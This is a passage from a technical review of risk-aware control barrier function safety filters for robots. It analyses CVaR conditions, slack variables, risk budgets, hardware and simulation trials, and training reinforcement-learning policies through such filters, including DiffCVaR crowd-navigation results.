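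*Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) uses the same smallest-β rule, with levels between 0.05 and 0.30. In a crowd of 30 moving obstacles, the rule succeeded in 76 per cent of runs, compared with 19 per cent for an ordinary filter. In a second test, the prediction errors changed during the run from a narrow bell curve to a heavy-tailed distribution, and the rule succeeded in only 4 per cent of runs, compared with 3 per cent for the ordinary filter.

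No choice of β protects against large errors that the model omits, as with a floor model that contains no skids. Suganda and Hu therefore added conformal calibration, which widens the safety radius when recent prediction errors exceed it too often. This raised success to 96 per cent in the dense crowd and 79 per cent under changing errors. Their filter used only 16 samples per obstacle, so at β = 0.05 the estimated CVaR is the worst of the 16.

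### Letting the score fall faster

A designer can keep β where it is and relax the retention rate instead. Liu and Belta, in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems*, do this with auxiliary variables. In the simplest case, the filter multiplies the score by a positive number a, which it can change from step to step. The noise-free condition becomes a(next) h(next) ≥ α a(now) h(now), or

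h(next) ≥ α × (a(now)/a(next)) × h(now)

Since a is positive, the weighted score has the same sign as h, so the safe set does not change. Raising a lowers the effective retention rate.

For the robot 0.3 m from the wall, reducing the retention rate from 0.5 to 0.13 makes the full retreat of 0.1 m admissible at β = 0.05. At 0.25 m, however, the robot would have to retreat 0.11 m even with a retention rate of zero, which exceeds the 0.1 m maximum, so no retention rate makes a control admissible.

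Liu and Belta designed the method for constraints that the control reaches only after several steps. A car's accelerator changes its speed at the next step but its position only at the one after, so a distance score responds two steps late. Without noise, they define ψ(now) = h(next) − α h(now) and then impose the barrier condition on ψ itself. Written out, this is

h(in two steps) ≥ 2α h(next) − α² h(now)

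which the present control can influence. With noise, they apply the risk measure to this longer condition, and the auxiliary variables give it room to relax.

The theorem guarantees that the nested risk of *h* stays at or above zero if a solution exists at every step. Auxiliary variables make a solution more likely but cannot ensure one. The proof also divides by *a* inside the risk measure. Positive homogeneity allows this only if *a* is known in advance, but the filter chooses *a* in response to the noise.

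The slippery floor shows the problem. The robot starts at one metre and advances 0.14 m. If it does not skid, the filter lets the effective retention rate drop almost to zero at the second step. If it does skid, to a score of −0.14, the rate stays at 0.5. The nested CVaR of the score after two steps can then be

0.2 × (−0.07) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.014

although the weighted score satisfies its condition throughout. A weaker promise survives for constraints that the control reaches in one step. Inside the safe set the right-hand side of the condition is never negative, so the one-step limit of β and the bound for a whole run still hold.

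In simulation, Liu and Belta steered a wheeled robot around a circular obstacle at β = 0.1. Only the filter with an auxiliary variable had a solution at every step under the original control limits. The other filters needed wider limits to complete the course. These results are individual trajectories, so they show that the method can help but not how often it does.

### Slack variables

The most common remedy is to let the filter violate the condition at a price. A slack variable s ≥ 0 measures the violation, and the program becomes

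minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + c s², subject to CVaR[h(next)] ≥ α h(now) − s

The slack s relaxes the safety condition itself, unlike the slacks for individual samples in the quadratic program. If s has no upper limit, the program always has a solution. *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the example of a car whose neighbour suddenly swerves into its lane. There may be no control that keeps the risk at the desired level, but the car should still apply the least unsafe control available.

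The penalty c has to be large. With a squared penalty, the filter uses some slack even when it doesn't need any. For the robot one metre from the wall, with a nominal advance of 0.8 m and a limit of 0.14 m, the solution is

u = (0.8 + 0.14c)/(1 + c)

At c = 10 the robot advances 0.20 m, and at c = 100 it advances 0.147 m. A penalty proportional to s avoids this error. Here any coefficient above 1.32 gives exactly 0.14 m.

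With slack, the guarantee for the original safe set no longer holds in general, but it can still hold for the next step. If the slack s is at most α h(now), the CVaR of the next score is still at least zero, and the chance of leaving the set at that step stays below β. For the robot 0.3 m from the wall, the full retreat requires 0.11 m of slack and α h(now) is 0.15 m, so this limit holds. At 0.2 m, the retreat requires 0.16 m of slack and α h(now) is only 0.10 m, so the condition no longer guarantees the limit.

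If the condition with slack holds at every state and s never exceeds some value s_max, the induction proof also works for a larger set, because adding s_max/(1 − α) to the score restores the ordinary condition. With α = 0.5 and a maximum slack of 0.1 m, the nested CVaR of the distance never falls below −0.2 m. A designer who knows the maximum slack can therefore place the safety boundary 20 cm in front of the real wall.

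*Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) builds the restriction into the optimization program for systems without noise. It multiplies the slack by the value of the barrier function, so the relaxation vanishes at the boundary. The method therefore requires that some control satisfy the unrelaxed condition there.

Most uses of slack come with weaker guarantees. The simulations in *Chance Constraint Robust Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2020) use sensor noise chosen so that no control can satisfy all the constraints. The controller behaved well with slack added, but this result is empirical. The theorem for the 2026 system of Wang and colleagues is for the program without slack, but the deployed system uses slack, so the theorem does not cover the steps where the slack is positive.

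A positive slack can at least serve as an alarm. When no β works, Suganda and Hu apply the least-violating control and request a different route or speed from the planner. They also tested an earlier alarm based on predicted risk over the next six steps. Under changing prediction errors, replanning only when the filter needed slack led to collisions in 9 per cent of runs, compared with 2 per cent for the earlier alarm, possibly because the better routes were already gone by the time the filter had no solution.

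### Switching filters under a risk budget

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) allows occasional bad steps but limits how many can occur close together. The car normally uses an ordinary barrier filter with slack, and a monitor switches it to a CVaR filter when bad steps accumulate.

The monitor follows the residual r, the amount by which the continuous-time barrier condition exceeds zero. Over one time step,

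h(next) ≥ μ h(now) + c r

where μ is slightly below 1 and c is a small positive constant. A step is good if r is at least δ. On a bad step r may be lower, but never below −ν. Good steps build up a reserve that a bad step can use. The worst case is a bad step at the very end of the window, because earlier gains have then faded and nothing follows to repair the damage. With a window of five steps and at most one bad step, the score is non-negative at the end of the window if it was non-negative at the start and

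ν ≤ (μ + μ² + μ³ + μ⁴) δ

Chang and colleagues set δ to 1, which gives ν = 3.8. A bad step may therefore lose nearly four times as much as a good step must gain.

This guarantee is deterministic, but it rests on strong assumptions. It applies only at the end of the window, so the score may be negative before then. With these settings, a car that starts on the boundary with a bad step could be about 7.5 cm over the line before it recovers. The monitor also cannot enforce its own budget, because after the switch the CVaR filter without slack only requires the average residual in the tail to be at least zero, while a good step needs a residual of 1.

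Finally, the residual must stay above −ν at every step, including those where the solver finds no solution. In the hardest test, the solver reported no solution at about 16 per cent of the steps in successful runs, though some of these reports may only mean that it ran out of time. The theorem covers such a step only if the control the car applied still met the bound.

That test combined scenarios with one, two and three pedestrians, whose positions were available to the car only to within 5 m along each axis. Each method had 300 runs across the three scenarios.

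| Filter | Runs without a collision | Mean closest distance | Mean tracking error | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with slack | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
| CVaR, no slack | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| CVaR, with slack | 97% | 12.0 m | 4.3 m | 75 ms |
| CVaR, adaptive level | 84% | 7.3 m | 5.0 m | 77 ms |
| Switching when the solver fails and the budget is spent | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |
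| Switching whenever the budget is spent | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |

Running the CVaR filter all the time was slightly safer than switching, with a success rate two to four percentage points higher. With switching, the car followed its route more closely and computed its commands in less than half the time. In further runs, the CVaR filter was active in only 1 to 3 per cent of steps, so a short intervention at the right moment seems to prevent most collisions.

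The result for the adaptive level is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues left out the dynamic zone, and they list the adaptive filter's possible levels as confidence levels from 0.01 to 0.50. In their formula, a confidence level of 0.95 means averaging the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, as the other CVaR filters do. If the adaptive filter's levels follow the same formula, it always averaged at least the worst half of outcomes, and its 84 per cent would reflect a lax setting more than a weakness of adapting β. If the listed numbers are tail fractions instead, the comparison is fairer.

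## Trials on walking robots, a cart-pole and robots with uncertain sensing

Most trials of risk-based filters consist of a few runs, often only in simulation, although Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred crowd simulations per method. If a filter has no failures in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is 95 per cent after one run, 19 per cent after 14 and 3 per cent after 100, and falls below 1 per cent only after about 300. Mestres and colleagues recorded four safe runs out of five on their ramp, which is compatible with any failure rate from 0.5 to 72 per cent.

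The runs also have to include some bad outcomes. On the slippery floor, a robot that takes 20 steps has only an 18 per cent chance of skidding, so even a filter that ignores skids would probably pass a single short test. If designers give the filter the same noise distribution that the simulator uses, a simulation can reveal programming errors and show how much the filter slows the robot down, but it can't show whether the distribution is right.

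Finally, a trial needs a good comparison. Most compare CVaR with the mean or with no filter at all, but an engineer's obvious alternative is a fixed safety margin, meaning an ordinary filter that treats the wall as closer than it is. When the noise only adds to the score and its distribution never changes, a CVaR filter is exactly this. Let m be the size of the margin, −CVaR[noise]. The CVaR condition is

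noise-free next score − m ≥ α h(now)

With s = m/(1 − α), this is the same as

noise-free next score − s ≥ α (h(now) − s)

which is the ordinary condition for a wall moved closer by s. On the slippery floor, m is 0.36 m and α is 0.5, so s is 0.72 m. An engineer who found 0.72 m by trial and error would get identical behaviour. CVaR still gives a reason for choosing that number, but it can outperform a fixed margin only if the uncertainty in the score changes with the state or the control, or if one condition covers several constraints.

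### The Cassie biped

Cassie is a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics. Its exact equations of motion are too complicated to give a formula for where its body will be after the next step. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore used a simple model, a kind of inverted pendulum on legs, that predicts the state once per step:

x(next) = A x + B u + w

Here x contains the body's position, its position relative to the standing foot, and its velocity. The control u is the step length, and w is the difference between the model's prediction and the result of the detailed simulation.

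To estimate w, they simulated several hours of different kinds of walking, found a polytope that contained all the errors, and drew random points from it, giving each the same probability. This keeps the range of the errors but discards their frequencies. Suppose the errors in one direction are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the largest error seen is 4 cm. At β = 0.1, the true CVaR is −1.75 cm, but a uniform distribution between −4 and 4 cm gives −3.6 cm. The filter would then behave as if it used the true distribution with β = 0.0004. A β of 0.1 in this trial therefore does not correspond to the worst tenth of Cassie's actual steps.

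All three of their scenarios were simulations with a nominal controller that did not know about the walls.

- A wall blocked a straight path. Without a filter, Cassie hit the wall. With β = 0.999, it stopped at the wall but crossed the line, and with β = 0.1 it stopped short.
- A wall crossed the path at an angle, so that beyond a certain point Cassie had to move half a metre sideways for every metre forward. With β = 0.5, it did so and kept walking.
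- Cassie followed a winding path between two parallel walls. With β = 0.5 and a condition on the smaller of the two distances, it touched neither.

The paper shows single runs and gives no failure rates. We would expect the result with β = 0.999 from almost any noise, because this filter in effect constrains the mean. A controller that keeps pushing forward therefore brings the robot's average position to the wall, and if the errors are symmetrical, about half of the later steps end on the wrong side. The comparison shows that Cassie needs some margin, but a fixed margin would have worked just as well in the first two scenarios, because there the score is linear and w is simply added.

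Akella and colleagues later described a test on the real Cassie robot at the California Institute of Technology. Cassie started along a winding path, and the filter changed the robot's course to keep it between two boundaries. A motion-capture system measured the robot's position precisely, so the test involved little sensing uncertainty. They show snapshots of the walk but don't report the number of runs or compare the filter with another. They argue that safe walking with such a rough noise distribution supports the method, but the robot may equally have stayed safe because the polytope made the margin generous.

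### The cart-pole

The cart-pole is a better test of whether a risk measure does more than a fixed margin, because its score is nonlinear. Singletary and colleagues simulated a cart whose nominal controller drives it past a line at position zero. At every step they added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the cart's position and the pole's angle and 0.2 for the two velocities. They gave the filter the exact noise distribution.

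The cart often crossed into the unsafe region when the filter used the mean, but it stayed safe throughout the one trajectory shown for CVaR at β = 0.01. Each solution took 0.7 milliseconds, so the filter could issue about 1,400 commands per second.

The score, −2a·p − v|v|, depends on the square of the velocity, so the same velocity noise changes it more when the cart is moving fast. With a = 1 and independent noise, the standard deviation of the next score is about 0.12 when the cart is at rest and 0.42 at one metre per second. A fixed margin large enough for the higher speed would be more than three times as large as needed at rest, whereas CVaR adjusts the margin automatically. Singletary and colleagues did not test a fixed margin, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

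In a second test, the cart started outside the safe set. The reported limit of 0.3667 seconds for getting back is actually a number of steps, as explained earlier, so one step should be enough. The cart took 0.08 seconds, which was over the limit if the simulation's steps were shorter than that. The filter's condition requires a CVaR of at least 0.085 after the first step, which makes a positive score more than 99 per cent likely. A later return would therefore suggest that the filter could not satisfy its condition at the start.

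### Robots with uncertain sensing

In the Cassie and cart-pole trials, the robot's current score was known. A robot that locates itself or its neighbours through noisy sensors has only a belief, a probability distribution over where things might be. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) proposed building the barrier function on this belief. For example, the new score can be the CVaR of h over all the positions that are possible under the belief. The filter then applies an ordinary barrier condition to this score. The paper represented the belief with a Kalman filter and demonstrated the method on a quadrotor with external disturbances and changing sensor quality.

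A Kalman filter usually describes the belief about a robot's position as one Gaussian, which is wrong for a robot that could be in either of two similar corridors. In *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces*, Vahs and Tumova (2023) instead used a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of guesses, up to thousands of them. They tested this on a real wheeled robot, an ABB Mobile YuMi, which located itself on a map with a laser scanner. The robot had to avoid an area that its sensors could not recognise as dangerous, so avoiding it depended entirely on the robot's estimate of its own position.

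The most informative comparison is in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* by Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025). They simulated an underwater robot heading for a target while another object moved towards it. The robot began with a belief made of three Gaussians, weighted 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and received no further measurements, as might happen in a cloud of bubbles. The filter used a lower bound on VaR, CVaR or the mean, designed to hold with 95 per cent confidence. The level was 0.1 for both VaR and CVaR. They ran each combination of measure and sample size 100 times.

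| Measure | Collisions with 200 / 1,000 / 5,000 samples | Timeouts with 200 / 1,000 / 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 3 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CVaR | 0 / 1 / 1 | 9 / 10 / 5 |
| Mean | 54 / 70 / 72 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The mean is clearly inadequate here, because it gives little weight to the two less likely positions. The difference in collisions between VaR and CVaR is less certain. Over all 300 runs, VaR had six collisions and CVaR had two, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time. But CVaR left the robot stuck 24 times, while VaR never did, which supports Mestres and colleagues' view that CVaR tends to be too cautious.

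Some of that caution comes from how CVaR is estimated, not from CVaR itself. The estimate uses the earlier sampling bound, which includes an allowance ε for missed outcomes. With 200 samples, ε is 0.087, so at a level of 0.1 the worst possible score gets 87 per cent of the weight in the estimate. With 5,000 samples it still gets 17 per cent. The VaR estimate doesn't include the worst possible score in this way. With 200 samples, it uses the 13th-lowest score instead of the 20th.

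The same term probably explains why the filter on the mean did worse with more data. This filter's only safety margin was the allowance for missed outcomes, which shrank from 8.7 to 1.7 per cent as the sample grew.

Han and colleagues also ran a test in which the object moved 20 per cent faster than the robot's model predicted. With 500 samples, the VaR filter had 11 collisions in 100 runs. A "robust" version that allows for an error of nine percentage points in the distribution had one collision. For VaR, this allowance is the same as lowering the level from 0.10 to 0.01, so the filter takes the second-lowest of the 500 scores. The test shows that a more cautious level can make up for a moderately wrong model. A fixed margin might have done the same, but they did not test one.

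### Learning the noise from flight data

Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues, in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, did test a fixed margin. They trained a neural network on the residuals of a quadrotor, the differences between where a simple model predicted it would be and where it actually went. The network is a conditional variational autoencoder, which generates plausible residuals for any given state. From these the filter computes a mean μ and a covariance Σ, and requires

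h(predicted next state + μ) − (λ/2) × trace(Σ) ≥ α h(now)

where λ is the greatest curvature of h. The authors call this risk-sensitive, but the penalty is only the correction term for the mean condition mentioned earlier, and the filter does not use CVaR.

In simulation, the quadrotor had to avoid hitting the ground, and the noise variance was up to 51 times as large near the ground as higher up. Each filter was tested in 100 two-second runs.

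| What the filter assumed about the residuals | Runs that left the safe set |
|---|---|
| No residuals | 56% |
| Learned mean, no covariance | 69% |
| Learned mean and covariance | 11% |
| True mean and covariance | 32% |
| One constant mean and covariance for all states | 0% |

The constant margin was the safest, though it kept the quadrotor further from the boundary. The learned filter failed less often than the one that knew the true distribution, probably because it overestimated the noise and so gained extra margin. The mean condition gives only a weak guarantee of safety. Even with perfect knowledge of the noise, the failure rate was 32 per cent, and the theorem for these runs allows up to 82 per cent.

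Cosner and colleagues then flew a real quadrotor, using about two minutes of flight data for training. In the first test they let it drop from about two metres, at least 50 times with each filter. The filter that ignored the residuals failed almost immediately. The other three, including the one with the constant margin, kept the quadrotor safe. The residuals varied little in this test, so knowing their mean was enough.

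In the second test, the quadrotor carried a 0.55 kg load on a cable, and the model did not include the load. The filter could not measure the load's swing, so the same state could lead to quite different residuals. The filter with the learned covariance had no safety violations, while the one with only a learned mean had several failures. The published curves average 14 trajectories. The result is good evidence that the spread of the residuals matters, but the comparison left out the constant margin, which had done best in simulation. The load's swing also carries over from one step to the next, so the noise did not meet the theory's assumption of independence over time.

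### A full-size car and other hardware tests

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2025) put a CVaR filter on a full-size automated car in *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance*. The car combined position estimates from a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) and V2X (radio messages between vehicles and their surroundings). It avoided a moving obstacle in the one road trajectory they show. They did not drive the car with an ordinary filter for comparison, so the test mainly shows that the system runs in real time.

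Their evidence for better safety comes from simulations in which a road user crosses the car's path at 4.5 metres per second, with 100 runs per filter in each scenario. The table gives the share of runs without a collision and, in brackets, the average closest distance between the centres of the car and the road user in those runs.

| Filter | Low noise | GPS error of 0.5 m | GPS error and biased V2X |
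|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, simple average of the sensors | 100% (6.2 m) | 67% (6.4 m) | 92% (6.5 m) |
| Ordinary, weighted combination | 90% (5.6 m) | 75% (5.1 m) | 90% (5.6 m) |
| CVaR, weighted combination | 100% (7.0 m) | 97% (6.9 m) | 100% (7.2 m) |

The last two rows show the effect of CVaR alone, since both filters combine the sensors in the same way. CVaR prevented most of the collisions but kept the car 1.4 to 1.9 m further away. Chang and colleagues did not test an ordinary filter with 1.5 m added to its safety distance, which might have performed similarly.

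The method of combining the sensors adds further caution. It uses a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of weighted average of distributions, with weights of 0.4 for LiDAR, 0.4 for the camera and 0.2 for V2X. The sensors have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 m respectively, so the combined distribution has a standard deviation of 0.32 m, although the combined position is accurate to 0.22 m if the errors are independent. LiDAR alone would be accurate to 0.1 m.

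With the ordinary filter, 92 per cent of runs were safe when V2X was biased as well, compared with 67 per cent when it wasn't. Chance can't explain a difference that large, which suggests that something other than the amount of noise caused many of the collisions. The bias may have made the road user appear closer to the car's path than it was, which would act as an extra safety margin.

*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different sensing problem, in which the robot does not know how many objects are nearby. A tracking filter estimates the expected number of objects in any region. If the number of objects follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that the danger zone around the robot is empty is exp(−expected number in the zone). Keeping the risk of an object being in the zone below 10 per cent therefore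 means keeping the expected number below ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. Like VaR, this constraint limits only the probability of a dangerous event.

Han, Chen and their co-authors tested the method in a water tank with a real BlueROV2, a small underwater robot with a three-dimensional sonar. An operator steered it without regard to obstacles, and the filter changed the commands to keep it away from wooden posts and a second moving robot. New sonar readings can make the belief jump, and a barrier condition that limits gradual change cannot prevent this. They therefore derived a separate condition under which the robot stays safe after such an update.

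A fixed margin can be enough when sensing is good. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a real quadrotor flew three times among nine cylindrical obstacles. The filter used no noise model and treated each obstacle as larger than it was. A motion-capture system supplied the quadrotor's state 240 times a second. The score stayed positive in all three flights, and its lowest value corresponded to a distance of about 5.5 cm.

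## Using the filter with reinforcement learning

The nominal controllers in most of these trials followed fixed rules. A policy trained by reinforcement learning instead adapts to the reward the designer chooses. The designer can therefore apply a risk measure to the return (the total reward of a run), to the total safety cost of a run, or in a barrier condition at every step.

### Risk in the return, the cost and the barrier

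Suppose the robot one metre from the painted line has to fetch a parcel beside the line. It can dash forward 0.9 m in one step, grab the parcel and back well away, which earns 10 points, or it can approach slowly, which earns 6. The designer deducts one point for each step the robot spends over the line. The slow approach never crosses the line.

After the dash, the robot's score is 0.1 with probability 0.94, −0.1 with probability 0.05 and −0.9 with probability 0.01. It crosses the line 6 per cent of the time, and its return is 9 when it does and 10 when it doesn't. The CVaR of the return at β = 0.05 is therefore 9. The dash's value under any of the risk measures discussed so far is at least 9, its worst-case return, so it ranks above the slow approach under all of them.

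Suppose the designer also limits the average number of steps over the line to 0.1 per run. The dash averages 0.06, so it meets this limit. But with α = 0.5, the barrier condition requires the CVaR of the next score to be at least 0.5, and the dash fails because its CVaR is 0.1 − 0.36 = −0.26.

With a larger deduction, the policy would choose the slow approach. The deduction has to exceed 4 points under CVaR and 67 under the mean. Risk-averse returns therefore do respond to rare failures, but the right deduction depends on how many points the task is worth.

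Satisfying the barrier condition does not guarantee a low total cost either. A robot that works near the line for 100 steps under a CVaR filter with β = 0.05 skids about once, so it spends about one step over the line, which is ten times the cost limit. A cost limit suits a designer who cares about the number of violations in a run. The barrier condition applies to every command, even in situations that training did not cover.

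Hau and colleagues apply entropic risk to the return. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Since entropic risk depends on scale, the parameter θ has to shrink by the same factor. With θ = 5 and γ = 0.99, θ falls to 1.8 after 100 steps, so the robot becomes less cautious as the run goes on. A late collision can be just as hard as an early one, so discounting may suit money better than robot safety. Hau and colleagues handle EVaR by solving the entropic problem for many values of θ and keeping the best result.

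*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses a CVaR constraint, for example on a robot's speed, with a learned penalty weight for violations. For navigation, its constraint variable is 1 when the robot violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. CVaR adds little in this case because constraining it only limits the probability p of a violation. The CVaR of this variable is p/β, or 1 if p is above β.

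Other methods add the barrier condition to the training loss, as *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes. This encourages the policy to satisfy the condition, but at run time nothing blocks a command that violates it.

### Correcting a finished policy

The simplest way to enforce a barrier condition is to train the policy without it and add the filter afterwards. The designer can then change the filter without retraining the policy. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) compares this approach with a training method that sometimes ends an episode when the policy violates a constraint.

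The drawback is that the policy was trained without the filter's corrections. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, point out that adding a filter to a stable controller can make the system go round in circles or come to rest in the wrong place. For instance, a robot may stop behind a pillar because the filter cancels every push towards the goal. They tuned a linear controller and its filter together, which removed some of the unwanted resting points in obstacle-avoidance simulations while keeping the system safe.

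A designer can also run the filter during training. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, did this to keep the robot safe while it learned, and found that the filter also made exploration more efficient. But the action the robot carries out may then differ from the one the policy proposed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the network that estimates future reward, on the action carried out. Otherwise, the training data would attribute outcomes to actions the robot never took.

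Training with a filter can also make a policy too dependent on the training environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) trained a wheeled robot with a filter around one set of obstacles and then tested it on 200 new layouts. It reached the goal in 17 per cent of them, compared with 81 per cent for a policy trained without obstacles or a filter. The policy trained with the filter had learned to avoid the places where the old obstacles stood. When the researchers left the filter's future corrections out of the critic's estimates, success on the new layouts rose to 63 per cent.

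### Training through the filter

A more ambitious approach is to include the filter when computing the policy's gradient, which the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy. This requires computing how the robot's actual control changes when the policy's output changes.

At the wall, the CVaR filter reduces a nominal advance of 0.8 m to 0.14 m. If the policy outputs 0.9 m instead, the robot still advances 0.14 m, so the derivative of the actual advance with respect to the nominal one is zero. An algorithm that ignored the filter would compute its update as if the robot had moved another 10 cm. In two dimensions, a filter with one active constraint blocks changes in the nominal motion towards the wall but allows changes along it.

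For a quadratic program, these derivatives come from the equations that hold at the solution. Active constraints hold with equality, and inactive ones stay inactive under small changes. Differentiating the equations gives a linear system that the algorithm can solve for the derivatives, without solving the program again for every small change.

In *BarrierNet*, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) made such a filter part of a neural network. The network learns a positive factor that controls how fast the safety score may fall in each situation, much like a variable retention rate. In the noise-free theory, any positive factor keeps the system safe, so training can make the filter less cautious without losing the guarantee. They trained the network to imitate an existing controller and assumed the dynamics were known exactly.

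The gradient helps more when the filter intervenes abruptly. Emam and colleagues found little benefit for a wheeled robot among round obstacles, where the corrections changed smoothly. In a car-following task, where the filter could make the car brake or accelerate suddenly, the policy learned much faster with the gradient, and some runs without it never produced a useful policy.

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) isolated the effect of the gradient by training two versions of a simulated four-legged robot. Both used the same noise-free filter to choose movements, checking whether the robot could still stop safely. In one version the gradient passed through the filter correctly, and in the other the algorithm treated each correction as if it had no effect on the derivative. In the hardest unfamiliar environment, the success rate was 61.4 per cent with the correct gradient and 6.2 per cent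 with the simplified one. In the easiest, the rates were 98.8 and 89.8 per cent.

Cinun and Hu also found that a filter does not always speed up training. Their own method needed about 4.1 million steps to reach 90 per cent success, compared with about 5.9 million without a filter, but ordinary barrier filters, which check only the present state, needed about 6.2 million. Rewarding the policy for needing fewer corrections did not always help either. In the hardest environment, success rose from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent when they removed this reward.

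The calculation has to be fast because training runs many simulated robots at once. Cinun and Hu combine some 2,400 safety conditions into one, using the same exponential weighting as entropic risk, and then compute the control with a formula. This takes 2.5 milliseconds for a batch of 100 robots, compared with 2.5 seconds for solving the original optimization programs.

Some designers remove the filter after training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot with a filter and a safety reward, and it then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. Removing the filter saves computing time on the robot, but leaves the policy's commands unchecked. *HULK* (2026), which also trains a humanoid this way, states that the barrier guarantee does not extend to the final policy. On the training maps in Cinun and Hu's tests, the policy succeeded in 95.1 per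 cent of runs without the filter and 99.7 per cent with it.

### How DiffCVaR works

DiffCVaR, a 2026 crowd-navigation system by Wang and colleagues, trains a policy through a CVaR filter. The policy chooses a nominal control and, for each obstacle, two filter settings.

Reinforcement learning can still tune β and the safety margin when the filter blocks the nominal control completely. At the wall, raising β from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the robot advance another 2.7 cm, and adding a 10 cm safety margin shortens its advance by 5 cm. The derivatives of the robot's advance with respect to β and the margin are therefore non-zero, although its derivative with respect to the nominal advance is zero.

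The system repeats the following steps ten times per second.

1. A neural network receives the last three observations of the robot, its goal and all the obstacles.
2. The network outputs a nominal speed and turning rate, together with a risk level βᵢ and an extra margin Δᵢ for each obstacle.
3. The filter selects the three nearest obstacles and finds the control closest to the nominal one that satisfies its conditions.
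4. The robot applies that control. During training, the algorithm uses the result to adjust the network, with gradients passing through the filter.

The reward is 20 points for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision. At other steps, the robot earns two points per metre of progress, with small deductions for turning and reversing.

Each obstacle may walk straight on or swerve to either side, and the filter imposes the earlier mode-by-mode condition on each possibility. With the extra margin, the condition for mode m is

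μₘ(u) − κ(βᵢ) σₘ − a (2RΔᵢ + Δᵢ²) ≥ 0

Here μₘ(u) is the mean of the barrier expression without the extra margin, σₘ is its standard deviation, and κ(βᵢ) is the Gaussian CVaR coefficient. R is the ordinary safety distance, and a is the constant that multiplies the score in the continuous-time barrier condition.

In the formula, the risk level and the margin have similar effects. Each subtracts an amount that does not depend on the control, so each shifts the boundary of the admissible set without rotating it. The main difference is that the risk level has a larger effect on noisier modes.

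The margin can also change the conditions more than βᵢ can. Suppose R is 1 m, a is 1 and the obstacle is 2 m away. Lowering βᵢ from 1/6 to 0.01 subtracts another 0.47 from the condition for walking straight on and 0.93 from the conditions for swerving. Raising the margin from zero to 1.5 m, which the settings allow, subtracts 5.25.

In the experiments, the policy cannot set the risk levels independently, because the levels for the three nearest obstacles always add up to 0.5. It can make the filter more cautious around one obstacle only by making it less cautious around another. To make the filter more cautious around all three at once, the policy has to adjust the margins.

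### Results in crowds

Wang and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with 20 moving obstacles, then tested each method in 500 episodes. They repeated some tests with 30 obstacles and others with 20 obstacles whose radius was 0.5 m instead of 0.4 m.

| Method | Success, 20 obstacles | Collisions, 20 obstacles | Success, 30 obstacles | Success, larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR filter, fixed level | 54.6% | 45.4% | 40.4% | 47.2% |
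| Ordinary barrier filter | 57.0% | 43.0% | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 58.2% | 41.8% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with an added CVaR filter | 65.0% | 35.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| BarrierNet | 83.2% | 16.2% | – | – |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% | 88.2% | 95.2% |

For the two filters without a learned policy, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed more than 40 per cent of the time, so the test provides no evidence that a fixed-level CVaR condition helped. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures of such methods to situations where no control satisfies the constraints and the robot cannot move out of the way.

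Adding a CVaR filter to an already trained policy raised its success rate by 6.8 percentage points. The same filter raised the success rate of CrowdNav++, which predicts where people intend to go, from 63.6 to 68.6 per cent. Training through a filter made a much larger difference, with BarrierNet reaching 83.2 per cent even though its filter assumes that obstacles move without noise.

DiffCVaR had 13 collisions in 500 runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate between about 1.4 and 4.4 per cent. With 30 obstacles, its collision rate rose to 7.8 per cent, and the robot ran out of time in another 4.0 per cent of runs. DiffCVaR's successful runs took 16.3 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 to 6.8 seconds for the other methods. This may be partly because the other methods succeeded mainly in easier episodes.

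### The margin and the risk level

In an ablation study, Wang and colleagues fixed the risk levels, the margins or both, and retrained the policy. The table shows the success rates with 20 obstacles.

| | Margin fixed at 0.05 m | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk levels | 84.8% | 92.0% |
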